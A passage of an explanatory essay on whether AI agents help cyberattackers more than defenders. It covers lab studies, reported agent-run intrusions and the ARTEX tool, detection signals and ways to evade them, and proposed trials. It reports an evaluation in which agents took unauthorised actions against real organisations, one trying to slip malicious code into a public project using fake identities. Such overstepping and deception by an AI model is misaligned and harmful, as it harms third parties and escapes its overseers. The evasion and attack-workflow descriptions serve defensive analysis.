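Such an experiment needs many more runs than any of these studies used. A researcher needs about 42 runs of each combination to tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one, with the customary 5 per cent significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Eight combinations would take 336 runs. AISI puts the price of a full-length run on its ranges at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the model charges would come to around $29,000. Paying people to defend the network during half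 of those runs would cost far more.

If the agent succeeded far less often without its written steps or its coded tasks, the critics would be right that people still do the essential work. If an agent with only a goal and a command line kept reaching the asset while defenders tried to stop it, the description that Xu's team gave GPT-4 in 2024 would be true of that agent. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would make the part of the experiment with defenders possible.

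## Does automating these steps help attackers more than defenders?

Xu's team expects attackers to gain more. In the closing discussion of *AutoAttacker*, the team argues that an intruder needs a language model only during the operation, whereas a defender has to run a similar model continuously to catch rare attacks. The team also fears that attacks will become frequent and need no expertise. Companies would then need much more secure networks, which cost more to design and run and make the business less productive.

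Rarity also hurts defenders through false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company checks each of its 1,000 machines once a day and that each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. That makes 365 false alarms a year. If one real intrusion happens each year and the checks have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, the expected share of alarms that are genuine is

0.9 / (0.9 + 365) ≈ 0.25 per cent

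Staff who have chased hundreds of false alarms could easily dismiss the real one.

However, the team's prediction that attacks will become common weakens its argument that defenders are burdened because attacks are rare. With ten intrusions a year, the share of alarms that are genuine rises to about 2.4 per cent, and the company spends less on monitoring for each attack it catches. The company is still worse off because it faces ten times as many attacks, but the cost of watching for a rare event is no longer the main reason. Defenders can also use ordinary software to check everything first and send only what looks odd to a language model.

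Defenders can use the same technology to test their own networks. A company that pays for one penetration test a year could run an automated one every week, and AutoAttacker's most expensive attack cost about $4 in model charges. The company knows its own network and can test from any machine in it without worrying about setting off alarms. Once it repairs a weakness, no attacker can use that weakness again. Singer and colleagues, who built Incalmo, also argue that security tools available to both sides have historically tended to help defenders more. But defenders still have to fix the weaknesses that tests find, and an intruder may need only one unfixed weakness.

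A program called ARTEX is a difficult recent case for the historical argument. The user gives it a goal in plain language and connects a language model, and a team of agents then pursues the goal. Its developer published it in the summer of 2026 for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been using it since at least August. Their campaigns took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and opened a route to more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service. The case doesn't refute Singer's team, because nobody has a comparable figure for break-ins that ARTEX helped to prevent, but it does suggest that the harm can come well before the historical pattern has time to repeat.

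### Does expertise still matter?

The best evidence on novices comes from RAND, an American research institute. In an earlier study, its researchers gave novices and technical users, some with a background in security, up to eight hours to work on hacking puzzles. Access to the leading chatbots of August 2025 produced no statistically significant gain, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles even with AI help.

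In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when processes froze.

This is a striking change in eight months, but the second test included no novices. The researchers operated the agent themselves and inferred that anyone able to install it could do the same. That inference is reasonable for puzzles, where the goal is fixed and the agent needs little guidance. A real intruder also has to choose a victim, judge what is worth stealing and avoid arrest. The second test also used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it changed two things at once. In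 at least one case, a model built on progress that a different model had already made on the target.

Evidence from real attacks is mixed. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against several victims at once. But in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), Microsoft lists established groups such as Salt Typhoon among the tool's users and says they are speeding up work they already did. So far, skilled groups seem to have gained at least as much as beginners, mostly because they can handle more victims. That is also bad for defenders, but it is a different problem from attacks that need no expertise.

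### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures, and doesn't regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI. But the first well-known attack run largely by AI agents happened that year.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a November 2025 report by Anthropic, describes how a group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.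 Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service in September 2025 and banned the accounts.

A percentage like this is hard to interpret. If an agent issues 800 commands and a person makes five decisions, the agent has done more than 99 per cent of the steps, but the attack may still be impossible without those five decisions.

The pattern was more common by summer 2026. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes campaigns in which attackers handed intrusions over to agents. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September. In every campaign, the attackers first got in through a vulnerable web application and then passed control to the agent. People set the objective and made the strategic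 choices, such as targeting a payment system, while the agent explored the network, collected passwords, gained higher privileges and moved to other machines.

Xu's team had simulated almost exactly this division of labour two years earlier. But the campaigns only partly fit the team's picture of a brief operation. One agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, while another campaign lasted 12 days, with more than 8,000.

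Unit 42 had reported a similar intrusion in September 2026, which took less than ten hours. It attributed the attack's success to efficiency and saw no new hacking skill in it. The attacker had an agent write an 80-page audit of the victim's security, much like the report a penetration tester would give a client. An outside analyst quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* called the attack "a human-directed intrusion in which AI orchestrated delegated tactical work".

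The biggest change in the autumn was the number of organisations targeted. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers a group linked to China. According to Trent's summary of the case in *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), a human operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or over 18 a day. The number of successful break-ins may be much smaller.

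Google's reports show the same progression. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, notes that in September the company had seen only the more advanced attackers starting to move from prompting chatbots to using agents. The October report already covers "highly-automated intrusions". In November, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that turns newly published software fixes into attacks on sites that haven't installed them yet.

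Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack with no person involved at any stage. People still built the system and had to give it access to language models. Investigators found comments in Russian in its code and victims' data on a server that the attackers used. The data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's own wording claims full automation for finding and exploiting weaknesses, which is mostly the work of getting in, so it is narrower than the headline. The Unit 42 campaigns are better evidence about the post-breach work that AutoAttacker automated, and people were still in charge in those campaigns.

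Anthropic sells AI models, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security, and Google and Microsoft sell both. An alarming report helps to sell security, and a report on the misuse of a company's own model also advertises what the model can do. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Unit 42 had already judged in August that the advantage had moved to attackers, a judgement that suits its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Still, the companies are competitors, and their accounts of most of these attacks agree on who did what. Selection is a more serious problem, because investigators can describe only the intrusions they found, and those may be the clumsier ones.

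### Can defenders detect an automated intruder?

Xu's team proposed two ways to detect a system like its own. The first is to monitor the edge of the victim's network, where defenders already look for traffic between intruders and the machines they control. Attackers will probably run the model on their own computer to keep their latest tools away from defenders, so the model's instructions and the victim's responses would have to cross that edge. The second is to watch for commands that a model seems to have invented, like the nonexistent component name in the Log4j task.

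The agents in Unit 42's campaigns reported back to outside controllers, which fits the first proposal. But that proposal won't work everywhere, because traffic from an AI tool on the compromised machine could look like an employee's normal work. Mandiant investigated a password-stealing program that used such a tool.

The second proposal was partly right. Model-written commands looked different from a person's, but the traces Faisal lists come from speed and style. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was typing and 1.4 seconds when the agent took over. In every campaign, the agents organised their commands under section headers and wrote overly detailed comments, and in more than half they left notes explaining their reasoning. Invented commands should become rarer as models improve, and attackers can change how their agents write and slow them down. At the human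 pace, 800 commands would take a little over five hours, which is a short delay for one intrusion but gives defenders more time.

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. The FBI describes ARTEX as noisy enough to trigger alerts, but in some intrusions it went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Automatic blocking doesn't have to wait for a person to respond. The FBI also reports that security software on the machines stopped attempts to reach domain controllers, including by passing the hash. Xu's team had switched such software off. The attackers CrowdStrike describes avoided protected machines altogether, so the protection seems to work where companies have installed it, and the machines without it become the obvious targets.

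### Limits on access

Another approach is to give the most capable models to defenders while keeping them away from attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said they were the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against cyber misuse and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available only to approved organisations in fields such as cybersecurity. If this works, defenders can look for weaknesses with a better model than attackers have.

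The answer depends largely on whether attackers need the best model. The FBI found that cheap Chinese models, led by DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common in the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. These models had no observable safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. Attackers can also steal access to restricted models. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services and using the stolen accounts to fund further theft. For these groups, the cost gap in Xu's comparison is even wider, because the victims pay for the model.

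A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't monitor or ban users, so any safeguard has to be in the model itself. Xu's team had doubts about making models "unlearn" attack techniques because it is hard to verify that the knowledge is gone. Moonshot took a simpler approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. Such a model may still be useful to attackers because of its general skill at programming and problem-solving, and anyone who downloads the weights can train it further.

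Withdrawing a tool after release does even less. ARTEX's developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. By December, researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90 per cent of which had first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The researchers counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved could appear twice, and some panels may belong to legitimate testers. Even so, the withdrawal clearly didn't stop the tool from spreading.

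### The risk from the tests themselves

Research on agents that carry out cyberattacks can itself cause harm. AutoAttacker's virtual machines had no internet access. In a July 2026 evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

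AISI's general security monitoring caught the problem when it flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and to require a reason for any internet access.

### What to measure

Counts of attacks can't show which side gains more, because they leave out the attacks that better testing prevented. A trial could measure both the attacks that happen and those that testing prevents. A cyber insurer might offer half of a large group of customers weekly automated penetration tests and help fixing the weaknesses they find, and leave the other half with their usual arrangements. If 2 per cent of companies normally suffer a serious intrusion each year (another invented figure), the insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each half to have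 an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1 per cent.

Investigators should also report times. Defenders can stop an intruder when

t(detect) + t(respond) < t(goal)

where the first two terms are the time to notice the intrusion and the time to shut it out, and the last is how long the intruder needs. AISI's one-hour response would have been fast enough for the three-hour intrusions that the FBI describes, but its three-day delay in noticing would not. Companies should record how long they take to install fixes as well, since attackers can now turn a published fix into an attack automatically.

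To test the effect of expertise, researchers could give the same agent to novices and professional testers and have both groups attack a network with active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with active defenders. If the professionals did no better than the novices, Xu's prediction about expertise would have come true. Incident reports would be more useful if they gave the number of organisations attacked, the number breached and the decisions people made during the attacks.

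The insurer's trial would answer this question most directly. The trend among companies without weekly tests would show how much attackers were gaining, and the difference between those companies and the ones with weekly tests would show how much of that gain defenders could offset.
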